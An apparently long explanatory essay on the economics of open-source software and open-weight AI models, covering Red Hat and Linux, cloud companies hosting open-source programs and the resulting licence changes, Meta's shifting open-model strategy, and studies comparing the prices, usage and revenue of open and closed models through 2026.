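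Red Hat's revenue rose from $1.53 billion in the year to February 2014 to $3.4 billion in the year to February 2019, and subscriptions made up 88% of the 2019 total (Red Hat, 2019). Net income that year was $434 million. IBM completed its purchase of the company in July 2019 for about $34 billion, or $190 a share. That was ten times Red Hat's annual revenue and 78 times its net income, so IBM was paying mostly for growth it expected later.

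Red Hat's early shareholders did well, but how much they made depended on when they bought. An investor who paid the $14 offer price in 1999 received about 27 times as much when IBM bought the company 20 years later, while one who bought at the end of the first day's trading received about seven times as much. Both figures account for the company splitting each share into two in 2000.

By early 2026 Red Hat's revenue had more than doubled under IBM, according to CRN's *IBM Starts New Fiscal Year* (2026). Growth had slowed to 8% in the latest quarter, and IBM expected mid-single-digit growth for 2026. IBM does not publish a separate profit for Red Hat, so its accounts do not show whether the purchase has paid off.

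When the sale closed, IBM and Red Hat also announced that Red Hat's Linux would "contribute to more than $10 trillion" of business revenue worldwide in 2019. That figure is the revenue of businesses that used the system somewhere in their operations. It might include a supermarket's sales if the tills depend on a Red Hat server, although the supermarket would still sell food if it used Windows. Red Hat's own revenue was about 0.03% of the $10 trillion, but the larger figure doesn't measure the value Linux created or anything Red Hat could have charged for.

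### Companies that ran Linux without selling it

Amazon was an early example. It began moving its website to Red Hat's Linux around 2000. In the third quarter of 2001, it spent $17 million, or about 25%, less on technology than a year earlier. The largest saving came from replacing expensive Unix servers with cheap hardware, according to IT World Canada's *LINUXWORLD*. Telecommunications prices were also falling, so Linux accounted for only part of the saving. In the following quarter, Amazon reported its first profit, of $5 million. CIOL suggested that Linux was responsible, but added that it had "never made any Linux company any money".

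In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing over the internet. Most of its customers ran Linux, and Amazon later offered them its own version at no extra charge. Some customers paid extra for Red Hat's version instead. In late 2018, Red Hat's programme for cloud and service providers was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $300 million. Amazon's cloud revenue alone was $25.7 billion that year.

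Google built its search engine on large numbers of cheap computers running Linux. It wrote software that kept the service going when individual machines failed, so it did not need expensive, reliable servers. By 2003 it had more than 15,000 of these computers. Google made money by charging advertisers, while the public used the search engine for free.

| 2018 | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
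|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat (year to February 2019) | $3.4 billion | $0.5 billion | 15% |
| Amazon's cloud business | $25.7 billion | $7.3 billion | 28% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $136.8 billion | $26.3 billion | 19% |

Linux accounts for only part of Amazon's and Google's profit. In 2005 IBM was offering Red Hat's Linux for $799 or more. Google does not publish the number of servers it has, but if it had two million in 2018 and would otherwise have paid $800 a year for the software on each, the bill would have been $1.6 billion, or about 6% of Alphabet's operating profit. Google could probably have negotiated a lower price or written its own system. Free software also let Google and Amazon change the code to suit their data centres and, as Bill Gurley argues about Amazon, prevented suppliers from raising their costs once they depended on it. But Google's scarce asset was an audience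 for advertisements, and Amazon's was its large, efficiently run data centres.

Google used Linux differently, on phones. It bought the start-up Android in 2005, built a phone operating system around the core of Linux, and gave that system to manufacturers for free from 2008. Phones complement online search, so cheap smartphones meant more searches. A free system also made it less likely that Apple or Microsoft would control how people reached Google on their phones.

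Google gave away the code but kept control through its app shop. Manufacturers who wanted the shop also had to install Google's search app and browser. The European Commission ruled in 2018 that this was illegal and fined Google €4.34 billion. Alphabet's operating profit in the table already has the fine deducted.

Google did not publish Android's results, but in January 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over Android's use of Java, said in court that Android had brought in $31 billion of revenue and $22 billion of profit since its launch. Google asked the court to keep the figures secret. If the figures are right, Google's total profit by then from Android, a Linux-based system it gave away, was more than 40 times Red Hat's operating profit for the single year to February 2019.

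### How much is free code worth?

Company accounts leave out what users gain from software they get for free. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to estimate this gain in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation. They estimated that widely used open-source code would cost $4.15 billion to rewrite once, and $8.8 trillion if each company had to rewrite the code it used.

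The calculation used two sets of data. The Census II survey recorded which open-source components companies had built into their own software. The second set came from BuiltWith, a company that had scanned nearly nine million websites to identify the technology behind them, as The Stack reported. The calculation then had three steps.

1. Count the lines of code in each package and use a standard formula, called COCOMO II, to estimate how many hours programmers would need to write it from scratch.
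2. Multiply the hours by programmers' pay. Adding up the results for all the packages gives $4.15 billion.
3. Multiply the cost of each package by the number of companies that use it, and add up the results again. This gives $8.8 trillion.

A package that cost $100,000 to write and has 3,000 corporate users would add $100,000 to the first total and $300 million to the second.

The $8.8 trillion is therefore a replacement cost. No company received it as revenue, so nobody made a profit from it. It also does not measure what users would have been willing to pay. If a free package used by 3,000 companies disappeared, most of them would buy a substitute from a company that could spread the cost over many customers, and some would do without. They would not each hire programmers to write the same thing.

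Whitacre (2024) made this objection in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* while working for the software company Sentry. Whitacre pointed out that in an appendix to the original paper, the total is only $177 million if one company rewrites and sells each package. That figure is also hard to interpret, because it is far below the $4.15 billion cost of writing the code once.

The larger total also depends heavily on a few assumptions. It ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, depending mainly on whether programmers earn Indian or American wages, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. One programming language, Go, accounts for over $5 trillion of the total, as heise online's *Harvard study* reported. The headline claim is that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. That figure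 adds the whole cost of rebuilding the code to a single year's software spending of $3.4 trillion, although companies would not have to rebuild everything again the next year.

The $8.8 trillion figure does not include Linux, because the data exclude operating systems. Villa (2024) argues in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars* that the true value is almost certainly higher for this reason. Villa was writing for Tidelift, which sold services connected with open-source software. Villa also cites an earlier estimate that rewriting Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, would have cost between $1 billion and $2 billion in 2000.

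The study is more useful as evidence of how few people wrote the code. According to The Decoder's *Study*, about 3,000 programmers, 5% of the total, produced 96% of the value in the larger estimate. Any pay they received was unrelated to that value.

Shane Greenstein and Frank Nagle had earlier applied a more cautious method to a single program, the free web server Apache. A web server is the software that sends web pages to a visitor's browser. Apache grew out of a program written at the University of Illinois, and Digitopoly's *How Much Apache?* (2014) calls it the most popular web server in the world. Because users pay nothing for it, Apache adds nothing directly to official figures for investment in software.

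Greenstein and Nagle's *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (2014) examined a 1% sample of public web servers in the United States and valued the copies of Apache by comparison with commercial software. It found that official statistics could be missing $2 billion to $12 billion, equivalent to 1.3% to 8.7% of the packaged software that American businesses owned. *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, a later study by Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, linked web servers to more than 200,000 medium and large American organisations between 2001 and 2018 and found over $4.5 billion of server software that official figures had missed or mismeasured.

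These totals are closer to what a seller might have charged, because a company that lost Apache could have bought a commercial server. They still aren't lost revenue, since some small websites use Apache only because it is free and would not have paid for an alternative.

### When cloud companies sold other people's code

Several companies that made databases and other programs for developers tried to repeat Red Hat's success. They gave away the basic program and charged for support, extra features or running the program for the customer. Cloud companies could also run these programs for customers. In 2015, Amazon began selling a hosted version of Elasticsearch, a free search program, without needing permission from Elastic, the company that developed it.

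The older licences let cloud companies sell open-source programs as services. The Apache licence and others like it let anyone sell the software in almost any form. Even the GPL requires a company to share its changes only when it distributes the program, and a cloud company that runs a program on its own servers does not distribute it. Customers already stored their data with the cloud company and paid it for other services, so its version was often the easiest to buy.

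Four developers responded by changing their licences.

| Developer and product | Licence change | Competing product | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, database | October 2018 | Amazon's DocumentDB, which accepts many of the same commands (2019) | None |
| Elastic, search program | January 2021 | OpenSearch, which Amazon developed from Elastic's last free version (2021) | Open-source option restored, 2024 |
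| HashiCorp, Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems | August 2023 | OpenTofu, which smaller rivals developed from the last free version (2023) | IBM bought HashiCorp, 2025 |
| Redis, fast data store | March 2024 | Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle (2024) | Open-source option restored, 2025 |

MongoDB wrote a new licence under which anyone who sold its program as a service had to publish the code for the whole service, including the tools for managing and backing it up. No large cloud company was likely to agree to that. Elastic and Redis later offered the same licence as one of two options. HashiCorp chose a licence that forbade competing commercial products but made each version open source after four years. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, said in 2021 that MongoDB's licence did not meet it.

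The developers argued that cloud companies were taking the profits from programs that others had paid to write. Elastic also accused Amazon of misleading customers by using the Elasticsearch name, and Amazon stopped using it in 2022 under a legal settlement. Amazon replied that the developers had chosen licences that allowed anyone to sell the software, and had benefited from the resulting popularity. It accused Elastic of mixing free and restricted code in a way that made it hard for users to tell what they were allowed to do, and said that its own version would remain fully open. Google instead agreed in 2019 to sell hosted products from seven such developers, including MongoDB, Elastic and Redis, and to share the revenue with them.

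A new licence applies only to new versions. Anyone could still use, change and sell the last free version of Elasticsearch, Terraform or Redis, so competitors built on those versions. Valkey, one of the results, appeared about a week after Redis changed its licence. Amazon then charged 20% to 33% less for hosted Valkey than for hosted Redis, so some of the benefit went to customers. The Linux Foundation, whose members include the large cloud companies, now oversees Valkey, OpenSearch and OpenTofu.

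MongoDB was in a stronger position than the other three because it had used a stricter licence from the start, and Amazon wrote its own replacement instead of copying MongoDB's code. MongoDB's revenue rose from $267 million in the year to January 2019 to $2.0 billion in the year to January 2025, about 70% of it from its own hosted service, though it still lost $129 million that year. Demand for hosted databases was rising quickly anyway, so it is impossible to say how much of the revenue growth came from the licence.

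When Elastic restored an open-source option in 2024, its founder, Shay Banon, said the earlier move away from open source had worked, because Amazon was now committed to a separate product and customers were less confused. Elastic had revenue of $1.5 billion in the year to April 2025 but lost $108 million. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $39.8 billion in 2024, mostly from renting out computing and storage, so hosted versions of these programs can account for only a small part of that profit.

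IBM paid about $6.4 billion for HashiCorp. In early 2026 it reported record bookings for the business, according to CRN. HashiCorp's first public shareholders had paid $80 a share in December 2021, but IBM bought them out at $35.

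## Is an open-weight AI model like Linux?

Customers can download, adapt and run an open-weight model without depending on its maker, much as they can with Linux. But thousands of programmers at competing companies improve Linux together, whereas a single company usually pays to train each new open-weight model and can decide not to publish the next one. Meta's chief executive made the best-known case for the comparison, and the company has changed course twice since then.

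### Zuckerberg's argument

On 23 July 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let the public download Llama 3.1, then its most capable AI model. Mark Zuckerberg explained why in an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward".

1. Large technology companies had each spent heavily on a closed version of Unix, and few people could imagine such advanced software coming from anywhere else.
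2. Linux overtook them. Developers chose it at first because it was cheaper and they could change the code. Later it became more secure and more capable than any closed Unix, and more products worked with it.
3. AI would go the same way. Llama had trailed the best closed models in 2023 and was competing with them in 2024, and Zuckerberg expected it to lead the industry from 2025.
4. Meta could afford to give Llama away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". If other companies built tools and chips for Llama, Meta would get better technology for its own services and would not depend on a competitor.

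Meta's commercial reasoning resembles IBM's when it supported Linux. Meta earns its money from advertising in its apps, and cheap AI makes the apps better. Zuckerberg was also thinking of Apple, whose fees and rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), skeptics said Meta had started late and hoped to weaken the leaders by giving away what they sold. Both explanations can be true, because a company that makes a complement to its own product cheap usually hurts the companies selling that complement.

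The letter simplifies the history, since cheap Intel-based computers and Windows, a closed system, also helped to defeat Unix. The Unix systems that lost were expensive and tied to expensive machines, so their defeat doesn't show that closed software generally loses to open software.

### Meta's changes of course

Llama did not take the lead in 2025. Llama 4, released that April, disappointed many developers, and Meta set up an expensive new research group. In July Zuckerberg suggested in another letter, on "personal superintelligence", that Meta would think carefully about what to make open, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*.

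In April 2026 the group released its first model, Muse Spark, but did not let anyone download it. People could use it only through Meta's apps and an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. *Life After Llama* reported that Muse Spark scored 52 on an index of ten tests, against 57 for the leading models from Google and OpenAI.

Meta reversed itself again on 10 August 2026 by publishing Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a single consumer graphics card, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Meta had promised to publish a much stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. Meta released that model on 15 October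 as Muse Spark Open.

By then Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek led in open-weight models, and businesses were growing wary of their AI bills, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Zuckerberg wanted the United States to lead instead and asked the government to loosen restrictions on training data.

Two of his reasons from 2024 had since weakened. He had written that competition was close enough that Meta would give away little advantage by publishing a model, but the 2026 essay calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". Meta has also started selling access to its models, so some people who download the weights might otherwise have paid Meta. Meta could limit both problems by selling its newest model and publishing an older one. Its developer site already lists Muse Spark 1.3, one version newer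 than the model it promised to publish.

### What the download contains

Linux's source code is text, so a programmer who finds a fault can look up the lines responsible, see what they do and rewrite them. An AI model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion of them, and nobody can tell what any one of them does by looking at it.

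A company that has the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on its own examples, such as legal contracts. But the company can't tell from the weights what material the model was originally trained on, so it can't repeat that training or remove something from it. Critics therefore compare weights to a compiled program, the machine-readable file that a software company ships instead of its source code. The comparison is a little harsh, because fine-tuning a model is far easier than altering a compiled program.

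The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. The maker must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The maker does not have to release the data itself, and some open-source developers opposed this exemption. Pythia and OLMo, two models from non-profit research groups, met the definition when the Initiative tested it, but Llama 2 did not. Meta disagreed with the definition and continued to call Llama open source.

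Licences differ too. Llama 3.1's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which kept out its largest competitors. The Apache licence on Muse Glimmer and on OpenAI's gpt-oss models permits almost any use and, unlike the GPL, lets a company distribute an improved version without sharing how it made the improvement. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model for free, which implies that others will have to pay or negotiate.

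### Who improves the next version

When a programmer at Intel fixes a fault in Linux and the maintainers accept the change, everyone who installs the next version gets the fix. According to the Linux Foundation, about 15,600 programmers from more than 1,400 companies contributed to the core of Linux between 2005 and 2017, so no company had to pay for all the work.

People who adapt an open-weight model improve only their own copy, which weakens the comparison with Linux. Supporters of the comparison can point to how many people are adapting these models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026, according to the latest version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025). But if a developer makes one copy of Qwen better at Portuguese contracts, Alibaba's original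 and the other derivatives stay the same.

Outside developers help the original maker less directly, by publishing training examples and methods and reporting failures, all of which the maker can use when it trains a new model. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, treat this as the main difference from Linux. The programs that run open-weight models are more like Linux. Developers at many companies improve free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp in the same way they improve Linux.

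The difference matters most when the original maker stops releasing new versions openly. When Redis changed its licence, competitors could build on its last free version. Developers can keep using and fine-tuning Llama 4, but to build a better successor they would have to pay for a large training run. Meta reports that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours of Nvidia chip time. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. No outside group has produced a Llama 5. Developers who wanted a better open model could switch to a Chinese one, but the supply of open models still depends on some company having a reason to pay for training.

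### Every answer uses a computer

Linux uses a small part of a server's capacity and leaves the rest for the customer's programs, while a large AI model may need several machines to itself. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which AI companies measure usage), but all 816 billion have to be in memory. At one byte per parameter, they take up 816 gigabytes. Meta says two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each, are enough.

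A free model therefore saves an application company only part of its bill. In the earlier example of a $100 payment, the application company paid $50 to a model company, which spent $20 of it on computing. With an equally good open-weight model, the application company could save at most $30, and the cloud company would still receive its $20. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2024 letter that developers could run the largest Llama themselves for about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

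Customers who run a free model themselves save less if their computers stand idle. Suppose a law firm rents a machine for $48 a day and uses it for eight hours. Each hour of use costs $6. A hosting company that keeps the same machine busy around the clock with requests from many customers pays $2 an hour. Large hosts can therefore often supply a free model more cheaply than a customer can run it.

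### Can a company be the Red Hat of AI?

Some companies already run open-weight models for paying customers. When Meta published Muse Spark Open, customers could use it immediately through Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. Like Red Hat, these companies save customers work on something they could legally get for free.

Companies that host an open-weight model have less protection from competitors than certification gave Red Hat. A customer who switches hosts gets the same model, often after changing only a few lines of code. Hosts can compete on speed and reliability, but competition should keep profits low unless one of them has much cheaper computing. They are more like the cloud companies that host Elasticsearch, except that most of them are small and the model's developer is one of the world's largest companies.

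The maker of an open-weight model receives nothing from companies that host it unless it has negotiated a share of their revenue. Meta did so for Llama, although Zuckerberg had said that selling access to its models wasn't its business. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that, according to a court filing, companies hosting Llama passed on part of their revenue to Meta.

Red Hat is trying to repeat its Linux business with AI. In 2024 it launched a product that combines its version of Linux with the open-weight Granite models, made by its owner IBM, and tools for fine-tuning them. It offers customers legal protection for Granite much as it does for Linux. In January 2025 it completed its purchase of Neural Magic, a start-up whose engineers were among the main contributors to vLLM, and that May it began selling a tested and supported version of vLLM. Customers can run it on chips from several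 makers and on any large cloud, and Red Hat tests other companies' models to show which ones work well with it.

This gives Red Hat something to sell whichever open-weight model is popular, without most of the cost of training models. The approach suits banks and government agencies that want to keep data on their own machines. But a customer who buys access through an API does not need Red Hat's product, because the host manages the software. IBM's accounts do not show whether the plan is working.

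In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a site where more than 18 million people share over three million models. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the site's revenue at roughly $150 million and the price at about 86 times that. By comparison, IBM paid ten times revenue for Red Hat.

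Hugging Face would have to grow enormously to justify that price from its own sales, but Nvidia could also earn the money back by selling chips to run open-weight models. Nvidia may also prefer many small chip buyers to a few large ones, since a large company may design its own chips. Google does this and can run its closed models on them.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia keeps that promise, it will maintain a site that also makes rival chips easier to use. Joel Spolsky criticised Sun's promotion of Java on much the same grounds. The purchase had not closed by 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), Nvidia was still aiming to close in the first half of 2027 and planned to pay about $11.9 billion to shareholders and up to $1 billion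 to keep employees.

### Does it pay to publish a model?

Jamison and Yu, economists at the University of Florida, tried to work out what companies gain by making their models open. Their data cover 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They gave each model an openness score between 0 and 1, based on its weights, licence, training data and design, and on how freely others could fine-tune and run it. They measured demand for each model by the number of developers on Hugging Face who built on it each month.

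Nobody can observe the benefit of openness directly, so they inferred it by assuming that each company chooses the level of openness that pays best. At that level, opening the model slightly further would cost exactly as much as it brought in:

cost of a little more openness = value of extra users now + value of a better model later

A company learns from what users do with its model, which helps it improve the next one. In the data, a hundred more outside developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of the company's next model, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the best model scored 0.575. Jamison and Yu conclude that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the cost and that long-term benefits make up the difference.

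The "less than half" estimate is not dependable. To estimate the cost of openness, the researchers first assumed that each extra user was worth 2.5 units in the short term. They then used that cost to estimate the value of a user and got 0.03, about 80 times less. They acknowledge in a footnote that feeding the new figure back into the first step did not produce a stable answer. The method also treats any cost that short-term benefits do not cover as evidence of long-term value, although a company may have misjudged. Six months after the data end, Meta released Muse Spark without its weights.

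Jamison and Yu's estimates of demand don't depend on the assumed 2.5. Greater openness attracted developers to weaker models, but the effect shrank as quality rose and turned negative at a quality score of about 0.43. They suggest that strong models are often too large for developers to run themselves, which makes openness less useful to them. A company with weaker models therefore has more to gain from openness than one with stronger models, which fits Llama's early years. Of the four main model families, only Qwen had a clear short-term benefit, and its developer, Alibaba, sells cloud computing that customers can use to run it.

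Xu and colleagues studied how open an AI developer should be when a rival is about to arrive. In their theory, the developer sells access to its model to a single application company and chooses a price and how much to disclose. Disclosure makes the model easier to adapt, so the application company uses it more and pays more in fees. It also makes a later switch to the rival easier, because published tools and designs may work with the rival's model too. But the application company gets better at using the first model with practice, and the basic version of the theory assumes that this experience is useless with any other model.

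The application company stays if *k* × *Q* is at least *η*, where *Q* is how much it used the first model, *k* is how much it learns from each unit of use, and *η* is the developer's openness. The table shows what the formulas give for the values behind one of Xu and colleagues' charts, in which the price is 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can range from 0 to 1.5.

| Learning from use (*k*) | Best price | Best openness | Customer's next model | Developer's total revenue |
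|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | Rival's | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Developer's | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Developer's | 9.0 |

When customers learn little, keeping them isn't worthwhile for the developer, so it opens up fully, charges a high price and lets them leave. When they learn somewhat more, it keeps them by disclosing less. When they learn a lot, it cuts the price to encourage use, and customers gain so much experience that it can be fairly open and still keep them.

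A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire. In the bottom row of the table, the developer would lose any chance of keeping the customer and would raise its price from 0.5 to 2.5. The application company would then do less work in its first round of adapting the model, 3.1 units instead of about 5.1, even though greater openness had made that work easier.

These results depend on three strong assumptions: both developers' models are equally capable, the rival always charges the low price, and the developer alone sets the price for using its own model. Once the weights are public under a permissive licence, other hosts can offer the same model for less, so the developer may be unable to charge the high price in the table's first row. Xu and colleagues also leave out research and development, so their theory covers how a company should price a model it already has, but not whether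 it could recover the cost of training one.

### Who pays for the next open model?

Advertisers pay for Meta's open-weight models. They were spending $59.36 billion a quarter with the company when Zuckerberg published his essay, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. That is easily enough to train models that earn nothing, but Meta will keep publishing them only as long as it expects the rest of its business to benefit. In the essay, Zuckerberg promises free AI for billions of people, with an auction for those who want to pay for more computing. Alibaba can hope to recover its costs through cloud computing. A start-up that publishes its best model will find it harder to recover its costs, because hosts with no training costs can sell the same model.

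Meta is also trying a discount in exchange for customers' data. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, a page in an online catalogue of models, lists Muse Spark 1.2 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. In return, Meta may train its models on everything the customer sends and receives. In *The ads model reimagines AI APIs*, the venture investor Tunguz puts the discount at $1.24 per million tokens, or about $12 a month for someone who uses ten million. He says the exchange "solves the business model for American open source".

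That goes too far. As Tunguz notes, large companies' contracts often forbid suppliers to train on their data. Many of the best-paying customers therefore cannot accept the offer. The exchange also works only when requests pass through Meta's computers. A business that runs Muse Spark Open on its own machines need not send Meta any data, and it pays Meta nothing if it qualifies for free use.

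## Have cheap open-weight models taken revenue from closed ones?

Open-weight models have taken a large share of AI usage but a much smaller share of spending. In July 2026 they processed 36% of the tokens that customers sent through the software company Vercel but accounted for only 8.6% of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Closed models were losing share there, but spending on them still grew by about 30% that month.

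No public source covers the whole market. Model companies publish little about how much customers use each model, and nobody counts the requests that businesses send to models on their own machines. Researchers therefore use data from services that pass customers' requests to models. The best known is OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection and charges the host's price plus a 5.5% fee.

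### A fifth of the tokens, a twenty-fifth of the revenue

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected OpenRouter's daily figures from May to September 2025. They estimate that OpenRouter carried just under 1% of all paid inference. Closed models processed about 80% of its tokens and cost about six times as much per token as open ones. Nagle works with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open models, and co-wrote the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software.

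The split of revenue follows from those two numbers. Suppose customers use 100 million tokens, and open models cost $1 per million. Closed models sell 80 million tokens at $6 per million, for $480. Open models sell 20 million tokens for $20. Closed models therefore receive $480 of the $500, or 96%. In general:

open models' share of revenue = *s* ÷ (*s* + *k* × (1 − *s*))

Here *s* is open models' share of tokens, and *k* is the price of a closed token divided by the price of an open one.

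In the week of 14 September 2025, closed models from the leading developers earned $4.2 million through OpenRouter, while open ones earned $142,000. Anthropic alone received $2.7 million, about 35 times as much as DeepSeek, the leading open developer.

Open and closed models differed much less in measured ability than in price. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2024, the best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's score, but a year later it took only 13. Competition explains much of the price gap. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Several clouds sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price.

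Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, with open models about 90% cheaper than closed ones with equal benchmark scores. They combined data from OpenRouter with records from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft and one works partly for Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

Their figures for usage are less consistent. The paper's introduction gives open models' share of tokens as "consistently below 30%", but a later passage reports that it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue, using the same marketplace, found a range of 15% to 30% between May and September, which supports the lower figure. The disagreement matters little for revenue, because even with 45% of tokens, open models at a tenth of the price of closed ones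 would have received under 8% of the money.

Cheap open models could also have cost closed-model companies revenue by forcing them to cut prices. There was little sign of this in 2025. The price of a closed model changed in only 0.9% of the weeks Demirer and colleagues observed, weighted by usage, compared with 10.5% for open models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as the version before it. Customers got more for their money because the models improved. The lowest price for performance matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. But most customers moved up to better models, and the average price they paid for input stayed close to $1 per million tokens throughout 2025. Prices might have been higher without open competitors, as Nagle and Yue suspect, but neither study could test that.

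### Did customers waste $24.8 billion?

Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by choosing open models more often. Closed-model companies would have lost most of that amount in revenue.

One of their examples is Qwen 235B, an open model from Alibaba. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% against 67%) and on programming problems (52% against 46%), and it cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2.00. Yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. The estimate makes the same comparison across the whole market.

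1. For each closed model in each of 14 weeks in the summer of 2025, look for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less.
2. If there was one, suppose that every customer of the closed model switched to it, and multiply the tokens they used by the difference in price.
3. Repeat this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among the open models. Customers' spending falls by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%.
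4. Apply 70.6% to an estimated $35.1 billion of spending on paid inference in 2025, which gives $24.8 billion.

The last step is the weakest. The $35.1 billion total is based on an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter and Anthropic, that spending was $8.6 billion in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth for the rest of the year, so about three quarters of the total is a projection.

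Anthropic's accounts suggest that the projection was far too high. Anthropic took about 62% of the leading developers' revenue on OpenRouter in the September week described above. The same share of a $35.1 billion market would have been almost $22 billion, but Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025, including subscriptions, was nearly $4.6 billion. The estimate assumes that the market was worth $35.1 billion and that OpenRouter's customers were typical, and at least one of these assumptions must be far off. Scaling up from Anthropic's revenue instead gives a market of about $7.4 billion and savings of about $5 billion, although this also treats OpenRouter's mix of models as typical.

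The simulation has other problems even for OpenRouter's own customers. It holds prices fixed, though a company about to lose most of its customers would probably cut its price. The savings it attributes to open models also include some that customers could have made by switching to newer closed models, some of which were also better and cheaper. When Nagle and Yue instead simulated removing open models, they found that users of those models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the whole market.

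The largest assumption is that a benchmark score measures everything a customer cares about. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and describe their result as the value customers placed on whatever the benchmarks and prices leave out. If so, the $24.8 billion could include sensible purchases as well as waste.

### What a price cut does to revenue

A seller that halves its price must sell twice as many tokens to keep the same revenue. Whether it will depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one. The table shows what happens when a price halves and the elasticity stays constant.

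| Elasticity | Change in tokens sold | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1.0 | +100% | None |
| 1.11 | +116% | +8% |

Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open model to estimate how each host's sales responded to changes in its price. Their best estimates of this price elasticity were 1.08 and 1.11, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the number of tokens sold by about 1.1%. At 1.11, a host that halves its price takes in slightly more revenue but has to process more than twice as many tokens, so the added computing costs could easily reduce its profit. The statistical uncertainty is wide, ranging from about 0.7 to 1.5.

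Some of the extra sales come from rival hosts of the same model. If every host and model company halved its price at once, none would gain customers by undercutting its rivals, and total sales would rise by less. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect lower prices to reduce total spending on tokens in the short run. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so customers' decisions explain only part of the measured response.

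Over a longer period, businesses find new uses for cheap AI. On Vercel's service, the average price per token fell by 13.6% in July 2026, while usage grew by 59% and spending by 37%. These figures don't show that the price elasticity of demand is far above one, because usage was already growing fast, and the average price would have been almost flat if customers had not sent a larger share of their work to cheap models than in June.

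Customers also switched suppliers less than the price gap would suggest. In the Azure records, which run to June 2025 and mostly cover OpenAI's models, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the rest still used one model for over 90% of their work. On OpenRouter, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and had little effect on usage of other companies' models.

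### Open models in 2026

By 2026, open-weight models had overtaken closed ones on the marketplace OpenRouter. At the start of June, they processed 69.1% of the tokens that the investor Tunguz could classify as open or closed. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), about twice what it had handled in most of 2025.

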